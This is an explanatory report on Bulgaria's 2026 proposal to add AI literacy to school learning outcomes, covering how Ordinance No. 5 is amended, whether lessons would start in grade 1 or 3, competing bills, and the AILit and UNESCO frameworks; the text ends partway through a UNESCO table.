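# Bulgaria's 2026 proposal to teach AI literacy from primary school

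## How Bulgaria decides what schools teach

In spring 2026 Bulgaria's Ministry of Education and Science proposed that schools teach children about artificial intelligence (AI) from the primary grades. It drafted an amendment to Ordinance No. 5, the 2015 ministerial rule on what pupils should know and be able to do in each area of general education, and presented a draft framework for AI literacy in schools. In Bulgaria's centralised school system, the state sets lesson content for each subject and grade, so the proposal's effect depends on how a change to the ordinance affects what is taught in classrooms.

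Artificial intelligence has no single agreed definition. *Изкуствения интелект в образованието и науката* ("Artificial Intelligence in Education and Science"), a 2020 ideas paper from the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science, uses a European Commission definition of AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals. This includes voice assistants, search engines and self-driving cars. Most current systems get their abilities through machine learning. To make a program that recognises cats, for example, engineers give it many pictures and let it adjust itself until its answers are mostly right, instead of writing out rules. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or other content on request. It composes its answers from patterns in its training material, so a fluent answer can be false.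 AI literacy means the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to understand, use and judge AI.

### The four stages of school

Bulgarian children start school in the year they turn seven, or a year earlier if their parents wish and the child is ready, and must attend until they are sixteen. The Preschool and School Education Act (*Закон за предучилищното и училищното образование*, 2015) divides the twelve grades into four stages. Grades 1 to 4 are the primary stage and grades 5 to 7 the lower secondary stage, which together make up basic education. Grades 8 to 10 are the first stage of secondary education and grades 11 and 12 the second, when pupils on the academic track specialise in a profile such as mathematics or "software and hardware sciences".

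Ordinance No. 5 sets expected learning outcomes, which describe what a pupil should know or be able to do by the end of a stage. An outcome for the primary stage is therefore a target for the end of grade 4. A later document determines whether teachers begin work on it in grade 1, grade 3 or somewhere between, so press reports that AI lessons will "start" in a particular grade can't be checked against the ordinance alone.

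### From the Act to the lesson

Parliament passes the Act, which provides for nineteen state education standards. These are binding national requirements on matters ranging from school buildings to pupil assessment. The minister issues most of them as ordinances. Ordinance No. 5 is the standard for general education. Ordinance No. 4 sets the framework for the timetable, including the yearly hours for each compulsory subject, according to *Legislation and official policy documents* (2025), an overview from Eurydice, the EU's education information network.

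The Act also lists nine groups of key competences that general education must cover, including digital competence. The ministry can therefore add outcomes on AI under that heading without parliament's approval. It also doesn't need to change Ordinance No. 4, as long as the new outcomes go into existing subjects and fit within their present hours. A separate AI subject with its own compulsory hours would require changes to both ordinances.

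For each general subject in each grade, the minister approves a curriculum that turns the standard into more specific outcomes. Heads of schools with "innovative" status may approve their own curricula and shift hours between subjects, but the outcomes in Ordinance No. 5 still apply.

| Level | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and School Education Act | Stages of school, key competences, division of powers | Parliament |
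| Ordinance No. 5 | General subjects and their outcomes for the end of each stage | Education minister, by ordinance |
| Ordinance No. 4 | Hours for each compulsory subject | Education minister, by ordinance |
| Subject curriculum | Outcomes, topics and new terms for one subject in one grade | Education minister, by order; the head in an innovative school |
| Textbook | Explanations and exercises | Authors and publishers, with the minister's approval |
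| School plan | Weekly hours in one school, including electives | The school's teaching council and head |

Textbooks can slow a change. The minister approves only those that follow the approved curriculum, lists them before each school year, and bars schools from using any others. Teachers choose from the list after consulting the school's public council. Since 2024/25, the state has provided the books free in every grade. A new curriculum ends the approval of the old textbook. For smaller changes, such as those that follow from a new regulation, the minister can ask authors or publishers to revise an approved book.

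The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's grade 3 curriculum for computer modelling, *Учебна програма по компютърно моделиране за III клас* (2024), groups its learning outcomes under digital devices, digital identity, information and algorithms. One outcome under algorithms is that the pupil assembles a finite sequence of blocks that carries out a cyclic algorithm, or loop, which makes a computer repeat an action. The blocks are on-screen pieces that children drag and snap together instead of typing code.

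The curriculum later breaks this outcome into smaller steps. In a topic on sequential and repeating actions, pupils use a repeat block, build a loop for a given task and look for mistakes in finished code. They also learn the terms "algorithm" and "loop". In the next topic, they read a loop that somebody else has written. The suggested activities include drawing familiar geometric figures by moving a character around the screen, which ties the work to mathematics. A teacher might have the class move a character around a square with four pairs of "move" and "turn" blocks, then with one pair inside a block that repeats four times.

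Teachers assess this mainly by looking at what the children make, watching them work and setting projects. The ministry recommends that new material take up no more than half of the year's compulsory hours and that exercises and projects take at least 34 per cent. Up to a tenth goes to revision and 6 per cent to checking what pupils have learned. Any learning outcome on AI added to this subject would have to share these hours with the existing material.

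The ordinance also limits how far the ministry can rewrite a curriculum. After a review of nearly two years, officials concluded that they could update some curricula only by changing the standard first. They explained this in the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Мотиви към проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба 5*, the statement of reasons for an amendment that followed in 2023. One of the outcomes they wanted to delete was "structures data in a one-dimensional array" (an array is an ordered list of values in a program). The curricula had to teach this skill as long as it remained in the ordinance.

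### Consultation and entry into force

Changing the Act takes a vote in parliament. In July 2025, for example, Prime Minister Rosen Zhelyazkov's cabinet approved a bill to amend it and asked the National Assembly to adopt it (Bulgarian Council of Ministers, *Решение № 461 от 16 юли 2025 година за одобряване на законопроект*, 2025). The minister can sign an ordinance without a parliamentary vote, but must first publish the draft for comment. The Law on Normative Acts requires at least thirty days of consultation, which the drafter may shorten to fourteen in exceptional cases by giving reasons.

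Consultations take place on a government portal, where anyone can read a draft and respond. An earlier draft amendment to the same ordinance, the Bulgarian Council of Ministers' *Проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 5* (2018), was open for comment from 15 August to 14 September 2018, the day before the school year usually starts. Most of the comment period therefore fell during teachers' summer holiday. The amendment appeared in the State Gazette, the official journal, two weeks after the consultation closed.

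The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science then answers the comments in a table, marking each proposal as accepted or rejected and giving its reasons. The first entry in *Справка за отразяване на постъпилите предложения от обществените консултации* (2020) came from an association of geographers in the Gabrovo region. They wanted geography in grade 5 to rise from 51 to 68 hours a year, and the national exam after grade 7 to cover the natural and social sciences as well as Bulgarian and mathematics. Ordinance No. 4 sets timetable hours, so the first request was unlikely to succeed in a consultation on Ordinance No. 5. A parent or teacher who wants extra hours for AI would face the same difficulty.

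An amending ordinance is mostly a list of edits to the existing text. The one that came out of the 2020 consultation, the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 5 от 2015 г* (2020), inserts "computer modelling and information technologies" as item 5 in a list of subjects and renumbers the items after it. Under the constitution, an ordinance takes effect three days after publication in the State Gazette unless it sets another date. Ordinance No. 5 took effect on the day it was published, 8 December 2015.

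Lessons change some time after the law does. Cedefop's *Curriculum update*, a timeline from the EU agency for vocational training, records that the ministry reviewed the general curricula for grades 1 to 10 in 2022 and amended Ordinance No. 5 in 2023. In January 2024, the minister ordered new computer modelling curricula for grades 3 and 4 (Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science, 2024). They first applied to children entering grade 3 that autumn, about two years after the review, with grade 4 to follow. A wider curriculum reform began in 2025, and the ministry planned some of its changes for the 2026/27 school year, so the AI proposal arrived while other parts of the system were already changing.

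Zhelyazkov's cabinet resigned in December 2025, and a caretaker cabinet ran the ministries, including education, ahead of the April 2026 election. The president appoints a caretaker cabinet when parties in parliament cannot form a government, and it serves until an election produces a regular one. Because an ordinance needs only the minister's signature, a minister can change school content without a parliamentary majority, and a later minister can undo the change the same way.

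### Where computing already sits

Computer modelling begins in grade 3, when most pupils are about nine, and continues in grade 4. Grades 1 and 2 have no computing subject. In grade 3, pupils first learn to switch a device on and off safely, type short texts and save files in folders. By the end of the year, they make an animated story or greeting card. In grade 4, they add conditions to their algorithms and synchronise the actions of several characters, as set out in the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Учебна програма по компютърно моделиране за IV клас* (2024).

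In grade 5, the subject becomes computer modelling and information technologies. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Учебна програма по компютърно моделиране и информационни технологии за V клас* (2023) introduces internet searches and the safe use of email. The subject is compulsory through grade 7. Informatics, which covers how computers structure and process data, has its own grade 8 curriculum, the ministry's *Учебна програма по информатика за VIII клас* (2018). Pupils can specialise in software and hardware in the last two grades.

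The grade 3 curriculum does not mention AI. Its closest material is on online safety. Pupils learn to manage a user profile, keep personal information private online and recognise the main digital threats, and a teacher or parent must supervise the creation of any account. The programming topics teach a different idea from machine learning. Pupils join blocks of code to set every step a character takes, whereas nobody writes out the steps by which a machine-learning system recognises a face. Teaching machine learning would require new material as well as a new learning outcome.

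Schools can already teach about AI in elective or optional hours, for which the head approves most curricula, and the ministry's 2024 guidelines on AI offer teachers advice. An outcome in Ordinance No. 5 is compulsory for every pupil in the stage, including those whose schools would never have offered an elective on AI.

### The 2020 ideas paper

The ministry drafted a paper on AI in education in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, with help from researchers at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, Sofia University and the Technical University of Sofia. Officials called the draft a "living document" and meant to update it regularly. They hoped to make Bulgaria a regional centre for AI education and research by 2025. They wanted schools to cover ethics and give pupils a general acquaintance with AI technologies, but they put more emphasis on training specialists, with more pupils going on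 to engineering and mathematics degrees. They warned that there were too few informatics, mathematics and physics teachers and that textbooks went out of date too quickly. They proposed a council on AI in education that would, among other things, find flexible ways to update curricula. They wrote that AI education should begin at the secondary level, which in Bulgaria starts in grade 8.

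## Amending the ordinance: what the draft says and which grade it starts in

The education ministry's draft amendment to Ordinance No. 5 would add AI and digital literacy to the curriculum for grades 3 to 12. That range comes from Velislava Delcheva, Bulgaria's ombudsman, who endorsed the draft in an opinion to the education minister. Her office summarised the opinion on 24 April 2026 in *The Ombudsman supports the use of artificial intelligence in education* (2026). Some press reports that month said the teaching would start in first grade. The evidence for third grade is better, though the ordinance's structure shows how a careful reader could conclude that it starts in first. What became of the draft is less clear. A new minister had taken over by July, and neither the ombudsman's office nor the press accounts of the draft mention a signed amendment.

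### What the ministry proposed

In May 2024, the ministry had already issued guidelines on AI for schools, with model uses such as preparing lessons or checking grades and absences to find pupils at risk of dropping out. The guidelines were not binding, according to *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Education System*, an entry on Better Internet for Kids, an EU portal about children's life online. Unlike the guidelines, a new outcome in Ordinance No. 5 would be binding on schools.

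Delcheva wrote in her opinion that AI should be a guide to knowledge and not a substitute for it. This principle gives teachers a direction but doesn't specify what a nine-year-old must be able to do. The ordinance specifies that through expected learning outcomes for each subject. Grades 3 to 12 span all four stages of school, so a complete set would include outcomes for the end of grades 4, 7, 10 and 12. Delcheva's office and the press summarised the draft without quoting those outcomes or listing the subjects. Their accounts are good evidence for the range of grades but give little indication of how demanding the new requirements are.

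The range does limit where the outcomes could be taught. Computing subjects could include them up to grade 7, but in grades 11 and 12 computing is a specialisation only some pupils choose. If the ministry wants every pupil in those grades to learn about AI, it has to put some of the outcomes in subjects everyone takes.

The abilities Delcheva wants pupils to gain would suit teaching spread across subjects. She listed critical thinking, checking facts, ethical responsibility, and recognising false information and algorithmic bias (a consistent skew in a program's results, for example against one group of people). A literature or history teacher could teach the first few at least as easily as a computing teacher. But the list is the ombudsman's own view of what pupils need, and the ministry's learning outcomes may differ.

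Delcheva also said the role of teachers would change, so that they act as mentors and guides in the digital environment as well as sources of knowledge. Learning outcomes describe what pupils should achieve, so they can define this role only indirectly, but the ordinance could also include rules about teaching. In 2019 the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science drafted a new article for it, under which teachers plan their own work towards the results in the curriculum within the timetabled hours. A similar article could set out what teachers must do when a class uses AI.

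Public discussion of the proposal has often conflated teaching children about AI with using AI to teach them. BNT's *Artificial intelligence in schools*, an undated report by Bulgaria's national television, opens with AI entering the curriculum and then turns mostly to teachers who look forward to using AI in their teaching. Two of them describe uses that do not require new learning outcomes. Petinka Karcheva, a primary teacher, expects help with worksheets for children who work at different speeds, such as fourth-graders who struggle with division. Yulia Kyurkchieva, who teaches mathematics, wants to generate exercises of varying difficulty and check them quickly.

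The ministry's largest AI project that spring, a four-year programme worth more than 126 million euros, was mainly of this second kind. Officials presented it in March with the example of an AI system that works out what a pupil missed during a week's absence and offers lessons and self-tests to catch up, according to Fakti's *MES launches large-scale project for over 120 million euros for artificial intelligence* (2026). A child could use that system for years without learning how it produces a recommendation or why the recommendation might be wrong. An outcome in Ordinance No. 5 could require schools to teach both, whether or not they use the ministry's tools.

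### First grade or third

The ombudsman's figure deserves the most weight because she was commenting on the draft itself in a formal opinion to the minister responsible for it. The state news agency, BTA, gave the same range in *Ombudsman Backs Proposed Integration of AI in School Curricula*, but it was reporting her office's statement, so the article is not independent confirmation. BNT's report of a start "as early as third grade" comes closer, because it did not cite the ombudsman.

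Grade 3 also fits the timetable, because computer modelling starts that year. If the ministry attached its primary-stage outcomes to computer modelling, no child would encounter them before grade 3, even though the ordinance would list them for the whole primary stage.

Suppose the ministry added the outcome "checks an answer from an AI system against another source" to computer modelling. Ordinance No. 5 would list it among the outcomes for grades 1 to 4, so a journalist who saw that heading could fairly report that children will learn about AI from first grade. An official who knew the timetable would say third grade, because that is when computer modelling starts, and children would first do the exercise at about nine. If the ministry instead added the outcome to Bulgarian language, which children study from first grade, the curriculum could place it in grade 1.

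This is the most likely explanation for the reports of a first-grade start, and it doesn't assume that the ministry made a mistake or changed its plan. It is still an inference, which only the subject headings in the draft could confirm.

A second explanation is that the ministry issued two versions, one starting in first grade and another in third. To do so, it would have had to publish a revised draft for further comment, or change the text after the consultation and explain the change in its table of accepted and rejected proposals. Delcheva's office refers to a single draft, and BTA and BNT give the same starting grade. The ministry could have quietly revised the draft before 24 April, but these accounts can be explained without a revision.

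Reporters may also have confused the amendment with the draft framework for AI literacy, which the ministry presented the same year. Unlike the ordinance, a framework can describe suitable activities for six- and seven-year-olds without requiring schools to offer them. Counting the 126-million-euro project, the ministry had three AI initiatives under way within a few months, and a short news item about "AI in schools" could easily have drawn on more than one. Such confusion could plausibly explain a particular article, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for third grade, because Delcheva explicitly named the draft amendment to Ordinance No. 5.

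Later reports of a first-grade start come from a bill by the political party We Continue the Change (PP), which is unrelated to the ministry's draft. On 28 July 2026 the Focus news agency covered the bill under the headline *AI влиза в учебните часове от 1. клас* (2026), "AI enters lessons from 1st grade". The bill came three months too late to explain the April reports, but anyone who searches for the subject now will find both proposals.

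On this evidence, the ministry's draft would start AI lessons in third grade, although its primary-stage outcomes would formally cover grades 1 to 4 as a whole. To start the lessons in first grade, the ministry would have to attach an outcome to a subject that first-graders study and write it into that subject's grade 1 curriculum, because reinterpreting the ordinance would not be enough.

### From the spring consultation to December 2026

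Delcheva addressed her opinion to Sergey Ignatov, the caretaker education minister. If the consultation ran for the usual thirty days and was still open when her office announced her support, it began no earlier than 25 March.

The ministry had just finished consulting on a different draft, *Проект на Наредба за изменение и допълнение на Наредба № 4* (2026), which would amend the ordinance on timetables and was open for comment from 10 February to 12 March. The ministry's explanation of that draft concerns individual timetables for pupils with special educational needs, some of whom have whole subjects removed or their hours cut by up to half in basic education and up to 70 per cent in secondary. The two drafts have similar titles and came out within weeks of each other, so their dates are easy to confuse.

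By early July the minister was Professor Georgi Valchev, whom the ministry's weekly newspaper quoted in the issue headed *Близо 95% от учениците използват изкуствен интелект за учебни цели* (2026), "Nearly 95% of pupils use artificial intelligence for learning". He shares a surname with Krasimir Valchev, who was minister in June 2025. Ignatov served between them, so the ministry had at least three ministers in little over a year.

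The newspaper's headline figure came from a survey of schools' readiness for AI by BASSCOM, the Bulgarian software companies' association. *95% of Bulgarian students use AI for learning purposes* (2026), from the national radio, BNR, reports that the ministry publicised the survey on 1 July. The subject evidently kept the ministry's attention under its new minister. Promoting the survey did not commit Valchev to signing Ignatov's draft, rewriting it or leaving it unsigned.

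The PP bill of 28 July is weak evidence that the amendment was not yet in force, because a party has less reason to propose AI lessons in law when the ministry has just made them compulsory. But PP might have wanted to go further than the ordinance, with an earlier start and penalties for misuse, which would explain the bill just as well.

The ombudsman's office, BTA and BNT all describe a proposal. As of December 2026, it is unresolved whether the ministry later adopted, changed or dropped it, so the April reports are not enough to call AI lessons from third grade a legal requirement.

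| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The ministry issues non-binding guidelines on AI | Better Internet for Kids |
| 10 February–12 March 2026 | Consultation on timetables for pupils with special educational needs (Ordinance No. 4) | Education ministry |
| 11 March 2026 | Press report on the ministry's digital and AI project | Fakti |
| 24 April 2026 | The ombudsman's office announces her support for the draft amendment to Ordinance No. 5 | Ombudsman of the Republic of Bulgaria |
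| 1 July 2026 | Radio report on the school readiness survey | BNR |
| 2–8 July 2026 | The ministry's newspaper quotes Georgi Valchev as minister | Аз-буки |
| 28 July 2026 | Press report on PP's bill for AI skills from first grade | Фокус |
| December 2026 | Adoption of the amendment unconfirmed | |

The planned start was ambitious in any case. BNT reported that the changes were expected "as early as the next academic year", with training for teachers. For a proposal made in spring 2026, that means 2026/27. The school year usually opens in mid-September, less than five months after Delcheva's endorsement. In that time the ministry would have had to answer the comments, get the amendment signed, approve new curricula and train teachers, despite a change of minister.

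The previous revision of the ordinance took much longer to reach classrooms. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science was taking comments on it in July 2023, and third-graders first used the new computer modelling curriculum about fourteen months later, in autumn 2024. At the same pace, a draft under consultation in April 2026 would reach classrooms in 2027/28. The ministry could save time by approving the ordinance and the curricula together and bringing in one grade at a time. Otherwise, schools might have a new legally required learning outcome in September 2026 but no curriculum showing where to teach it.

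### Bills to change the Act

Several politicians have tried to do similar things through the Preschool and School Education Act. The cabinet's own 2025 bill was prominent for reasons other than AI. In its statement of reasons, the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science set out plans for intensive Bulgarian lessons for children who don't speak the language well enough, new mathematics schools, compulsory yearly teacher training and a new ungraded subject, "virtues and religions".

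One part of that bill would have helped any later reform on AI. The ministry complained that when a curriculum changes on one topic, nobody can revise only the affected part of the textbook. It proposed treating textbooks as sets of separable topics and allowing fully electronic editions. The change would matter more for AI than for most subjects, because a chapter on chatbots written in 2026 will probably need replacing well before a chapter on fractions.

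Democratic Bulgaria, an opposition alliance, tabled a competing bill that would have made AI and digital skills a priority in the Act. Its sponsors also wanted legal definitions of "quality education" and "well-being", their own subject called "Virtues" with optional religion lessons alongside it, and a ban on teachers using mobile phones in class, according to BTA's *Democratic Bulgaria Tables Amendments to Education Act to Prioritize AI*. This bill, too, had little chance of being judged on AI alone, since a member of parliament who supported AI lessons might still have voted against it over religion.

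Another opposition bill from 2025, *Закон за използването и развитието на изкуствения интелект* ("Act on the Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence"), proposed a general law on AI. Its sponsors addressed it to the 51st National Assembly, which the April 2026 election has since replaced. Even if parliament had passed it, the education minister would still have had to decide what fourth-graders should know about AI. The copy on Democratic Bulgaria's website has a covering letter for a different bill, on criminal procedure.

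PP's bill of July 2026 would bring the use of AI, critical thinking and social skills into all suitable subjects and project work from 2027/28. Pupils would debate regularly to practise independent judgement. The party argued that schools cannot prepare children for new occupations or for life in ten years, and that these skills must enter the curricula from first grade. It presented the bill partly as an answer to aggression and distrust in schools, which explains why the bill includes teamwork and communication as well as AI.

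PP also wants rules for conduct. As Фокус reported, pupils would have to declare when they had used AI in an assignment. Schools would adopt their own rules on AI and tell the public which systems they use, teachers would get specialised training, and there would be sanctions for abuse. An expected outcome can require that pupils learn to acknowledge help from a chatbot, but it can't set the consequences for a pupil who hides it.

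A school can act on this without waiting for parliament, because pupils can already be punished for breaking the school's own rules, as well as the Act and the ordinances under it. The PP bill would replace each school's choice with a national duty, but its sanctions could be hard to apply. In its reasons for the 2025 bill, the ministry wrote that the procedure for punishing pupils is so burdensome that schools struggle to use it. Schools may punish a pupil only after trying other ways to change the pupil's motivation and behaviour. A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay would also have to show that it did, so a duty to declare AI use may work better as a classroom habit than as grounds for punishment.

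### An ordinance or an Act

An ordinance is the faster way to change what schools teach. The minister issued the original Ordinance No. 5 on 30 November 2015, two months after parliament passed the Act on 30 September. The ordinance was in force by 8 December, but the Act did not take effect for most schools until 1 August 2016.

The subject "virtues and religions" suggests how long a change can take when it begins with a bill. It was already under discussion in June 2025. By summer 2026, Аз-буки (2026) was announcing that pupils would study it from 2028/29, more than three years after the cabinet proposed it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a new subject needs its own hours, teachers and books, while AI outcomes could be added to existing subjects. But even a small amendment to the Act has to wait its turn in parliament, and it can lose its majority if the cabinet falls.

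Parliament would also leave much of the work to the ministry. According to Eurydice's *National reforms in school education*, when Parliament changed the Act to let school-leavers resit the final examination after an unsatisfactory mark, the ministry had to draft an amendment to Ordinance No. 11, on assessment, before anyone could use the new right. PP's bill would need similar follow-up. Parliament could declare that AI skills belong in every suitable subject, but a teacher would still need an outcome in Ordinance No. 5 and a curriculum for the grade.

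That makes the bill's timetable tight. The 2027/28 school year starts a little under fourteen months after late July 2026, and the ministry needed roughly that long in 2023 and 2024 for the ordinance and curricula alone. Parliament would have to pass the bill almost at once, or the ministry would have to start drafting before the vote. Adopting the existing draft amendment first and adding grades 1 and 2 later would achieve PP's goal sooner.

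In practice, the Act has been less stable than the ordinance, although the usual argument for an Act is that it lasts longer, since a later minister can remove an outcome from an ordinance but cannot repeal a duty that parliament has written into law. Parliament changed the Act seven times from 2016 to the end of 2018, according to the list of amendments at the head of the Council of Ministers' 2025 bill. The ministry changed Ordinance No. 5 once in that period, but published further drafts in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2026.

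Some of the amendments to the Act may have been minor, but their number is still a reason not to treat an Act as permanent. AI lessons depend at least as much on whether successive ministers keep them in the curricula as on the Act. A short clause in the Act naming AI literacy as an aim would offer some protection, because a minister who removed every AI outcome would be going against the law. The detailed outcomes are better left in the ordinance, where the ministry can update them when the technology changes.

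The two routes allow different kinds of scrutiny. In the 2023 consultation on the ordinance, Maria Simeonova, a history and geography teacher in Varna, emailed her views on the geography outcomes. She accepted that a curriculum built around competences, meaning what pupils can do with their knowledge, required changes to the standard. Because the ministry answers such comments, a teacher who finds an AI outcome unworkable can object directly to its exact wording.

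The weakness is that the ministry writes the draft, judges the objections and issues the final text. In spring 2026 it did so under a caretaker minister, in a cabinet that parliament had not elected. Delcheva's support gave the draft some outside authority, but she can only make recommendations, and the ministry was free to set aside the risks she identified, including the lack of clear ways to assess the new skills.

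A cabinet bill also goes through consultation, and the government can ignore critics there too. In June 2025 the National Network for Children, a coalition of children's organisations, sent the ministry a negative opinion on the bill as a whole, and the cabinet approved it the next month. But parliament then had to debate and vote on the bill in public, and its members could amend or reject it. Parliamentary scrutiny adds little to a list of learning outcomes, because few members of parliament will know what a nine-year-old can grasp about machine learning. It adds more to rules that restrict or punish pupils, or that require schools to disclose the systems they use.

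The ministry's choice of an ordinance was therefore reasonable for the lessons. There is a stronger case for putting PP's proposals on declared use, disclosure and sanctions in the Act, and parliament could adopt them whether AI lessons begin in first grade or third.

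## Defining AI literacy: the ministry's draft framework and its international models

The draft framework is the least documented part of the ministry's 2026 proposal. Official and press accounts from that spring do not name its authors, list its competences or mention levels by age. The framework would legally bind schools only where the minister wrote its content into the ordinance or a subject curriculum.

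Officials could draw on two international models. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced the AILit Framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary education. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published its *AI competency framework for students* in 2024 to help countries put learning objectives on AI into official curricula.

### The Bulgarian draft and its predecessors

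The 2026 framework is easy to confuse with one that Galin Tsokov promised when he was education minister, a post he had left by June 2025. Tsokov told journalists in Varna that the ministry would develop an AI framework for schools within weeks, together with experts and social partners, according to BTA's *AI Implementation Framework for Schools to Be Developed*. His promise most likely led to the non-binding guidelines of 2024. He assigned them to a working group that was also planning digital education for the next five to ten years, Аз-буки reported.

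The ministry's January 2024 draft guidelines (МОН, 2024) start with what AI is and which beliefs about it are myths, then cover large language models (the systems behind chatbots), risks and prohibited uses. Much of the rest advises heads, administrators and teachers, whereas an AI literacy framework has to set out what pupils should be able to do.

The best clue to the 2026 draft is the ministry's comments on the AILit Framework. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science was one of eleven EU education ministries that commented on the European draft, according to a footnote in *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the OECD and European Union's German edition of the framework. The consultation ran from May to October 2025, so Bulgarian officials knew the text months before they presented their own. If they borrowed from it, they probably used the 2025 draft, because the final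 version came out on 18 June 2026. The ministry could also draw on the BASSCOM readiness survey, which it commissioned and which ran from October 2025 to March 2026.

It is unclear what later happened to either the framework or the amendment. On 24 September 2026, the newspaper *Standart* ran the headline "Artificial intelligence enters the classroom. New rules in school" above remarks by Professor Georgi Valchev of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science. The "new rules" could be the framework, the amendment or a code of conduct for pupils.

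### What counts as AI literacy

The European Commission and the OECD define AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. This definition, from the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, offers teachers little help in planning lessons. The abstract of the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* is more practical, describing pupils who understand how AI systems work, evaluate their outputs critically and use them ethically and creatively.

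*What is AI Literacy?*, by the American education non-profit Digital Promise, uses almost the same three verbs: understand, evaluate and use. It defines AI literacy as knowledge and skills and leaves out attitudes. The EU's AI Act also defines AI literacy, mainly for organisations that supply or use AI and for the people their systems affect. Its definition concerns informed deployment and awareness of risks, so it is of limited help in planning lessons for children.

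All of these definitions require more than the ability to use a chatbot. They differ on whether AI literacy includes attitudes and whether pupils should learn to shape AI systems as well as use them. Frameworks vary widely enough that *AI Literacy Frameworks*, an online comparison by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, sorts them by their emphasis on nine domains, from technical skills to socio-political engagement.

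The disagreement over attitudes matters for grading in Bulgaria. A teacher can check whether a pupil found the mistake in an AI answer, but curiosity and empathy, both attitudes in the AILit Framework, are much harder to grade fairly. The ministry could include them as aims in its framework without making them outcomes in the ordinance.

### The AILit Framework

The Commission and the OECD developed the framework with a group of outside experts and CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly known as Code.org. The framework is not binding, and they expect countries to adapt it. It also informs the PISA 2029 test of media and AI literacy.

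The English text of *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026) has nineteen competences in four domains. Each competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes.

| Domain | What pupils learn to do |
|---|---|
| Engage with AI (7 competences) | Recognise AI's influence; describe how it works without common misconceptions; accept, revise or reject its outputs; examine its recommendations; compare its use of energy and resources; explain how it can amplify bias; judge its use against ethical principles |
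| Create with AI (4) | Explore new angles on their own ideas; visualise and prototype ideas; direct generative AI to get feedback; analyse its effects on authenticity and intellectual property |
| Manage AI (4) | Decide whether a task calls for AI; choose a suitable kind of AI; split a problem between people and AI; monitor how the work goes |
| Shape AI (4) | Investigate a system's purpose, users and limits; evaluate it against criteria; design with attention to data; improve a system for people's benefit |

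"Engage with AI" is the foundation, and many of its activities need no computer. Pupils discuss why "AI thinks" is a misleading phrase, or list the classroom devices that need charging and cooling before learning that AI systems need electricity too. To learn about bias, they consider what data a computer could collect about a classmate, such as height or favourite colour, and what those facts would leave out.

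Under Create with AI, pupils use AI more directly. They might generate a picture of "winter", explain how their instructions shaped it and assess how well it matches what they had in mind. In a more cautious exercise, they brainstorm on their own before looking at AI suggestions, then discuss whether the suggestions affected their originality or confidence.

Manage AI includes the exercise that would add most to Bulgaria's present computing lessons. Pupils sort pictures of rubbish. They first consider why random sorting would fail, then give fixed rules to a classmate playing a robot. When new pictures don't fit the rules, the class discusses how a system could use patterns in collected data instead. Third-graders in Bulgaria already write step-by-step instructions in computer modelling, so the exercise would build on this to introduce the basic idea of machine learning.

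Shape AI comes last because it relies on the other three domains. Its most demanding project has teams design or modify a model that uses local environmental data to warn people with asthma. The aim is for pupils to see that people choose how AI systems work. Schools without the technical staff can look for outside partners.

Every competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced expectation, each with a classroom scenario. That makes fifty-seven expectations, far more than Bulgaria could add to existing subjects without taking time from something else. The OECD and European Union accept that teachers cannot cover every aspect in equal detail and encourage them to prioritise.

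The levels are not tied to ages or grades, because pupils start with different knowledge of AI. This suits a teacher who knows the class, but the ministry has to write outcomes for the end of each stage. It also cannot simply assign the basic level to primary school. One basic scenario has pupils read model cards, which are technical summaries of an AI system's training data, uses and limits. An advanced one has them vote on a class pet, draw a bar chart and compare it with results from the whole school. Most nine-year-olds would find the advanced scenario easier, so officials would need to sort the activities themselves.

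They should also work from the web edition of the AILit Framework, because the PDF appears to contain a copying error. In the PDF, the competence on intellectual property has the same links to knowledge and skills as the one on visualising ideas. The web edition links it to a point about copyrighted material in training data, which makes far more sense.

Translation can also change the emphasis. In German, "Manage AI" became *KI gezielt einsetzen*, roughly "use AI purposefully", which loses some of the sense of supervision. The licence allows Bulgaria to adapt the text if it credits the original and states that the adaptation is not an official OECD or EU view.

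### From the May 2025 draft to the final version

The draft had twenty-two competences, and its fourth domain was "design AI", according to the European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2025). The final version has nineteen competences and replaces "design" with "shape". The draft also had five areas of knowledge and five attitudes, according to AVID Open Access' *An AI Literacy Framework*, a guide for teachers. The final version has four areas of knowledge and six attitudes.

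The additions matter more than the new totals. The Commission and the OECD had issued the 2025 text as a draft for comment, and more than 2,000 people responded. Many asked for levels of progression so that teachers could use the competences in class. Others thought the draft was too positive about AI in pupils' lives, gave too little attention to AI's environmental harms and should do more to help pupils reflect on their own thinking.

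The final version adds the three levels and more material on reflection and self-regulation. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, also points to scenarios that teach AI concepts offline or with little technology, and to the idea that refusing to use AI can be a responsible choice. If Bulgarian officials worked from the 2025 draft, they missed the levels and some of the material best suited to primary schools. They should compare their text with the final version before settling any outcomes.

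Finnegan (2025) reported in *From Draft to Dialogue* that 84 per cent of respondents to a survey on the draft saw a real need for the framework and 81 per cent said they were likely to adopt it. People who volunteer to comment on an AI literacy framework probably care more about the subject than the average teacher, so these figures are weak evidence of how widely schools would use it.

### UNESCO's framework for students

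UNESCO's framework is smaller and more regular. It has four dimensions and three levels of progression, which together make a grid of twelve competences.

| Dimension | Understand | Apply | Create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred mindset | Human agency | Human accountability | Citizenship in the era of AI |
| Ethics of AI | Embodied ethics | Safe and responsible use | Ethics by design |
| AI techniques and applications | AI foundations | Application skills | Creating AI tools |
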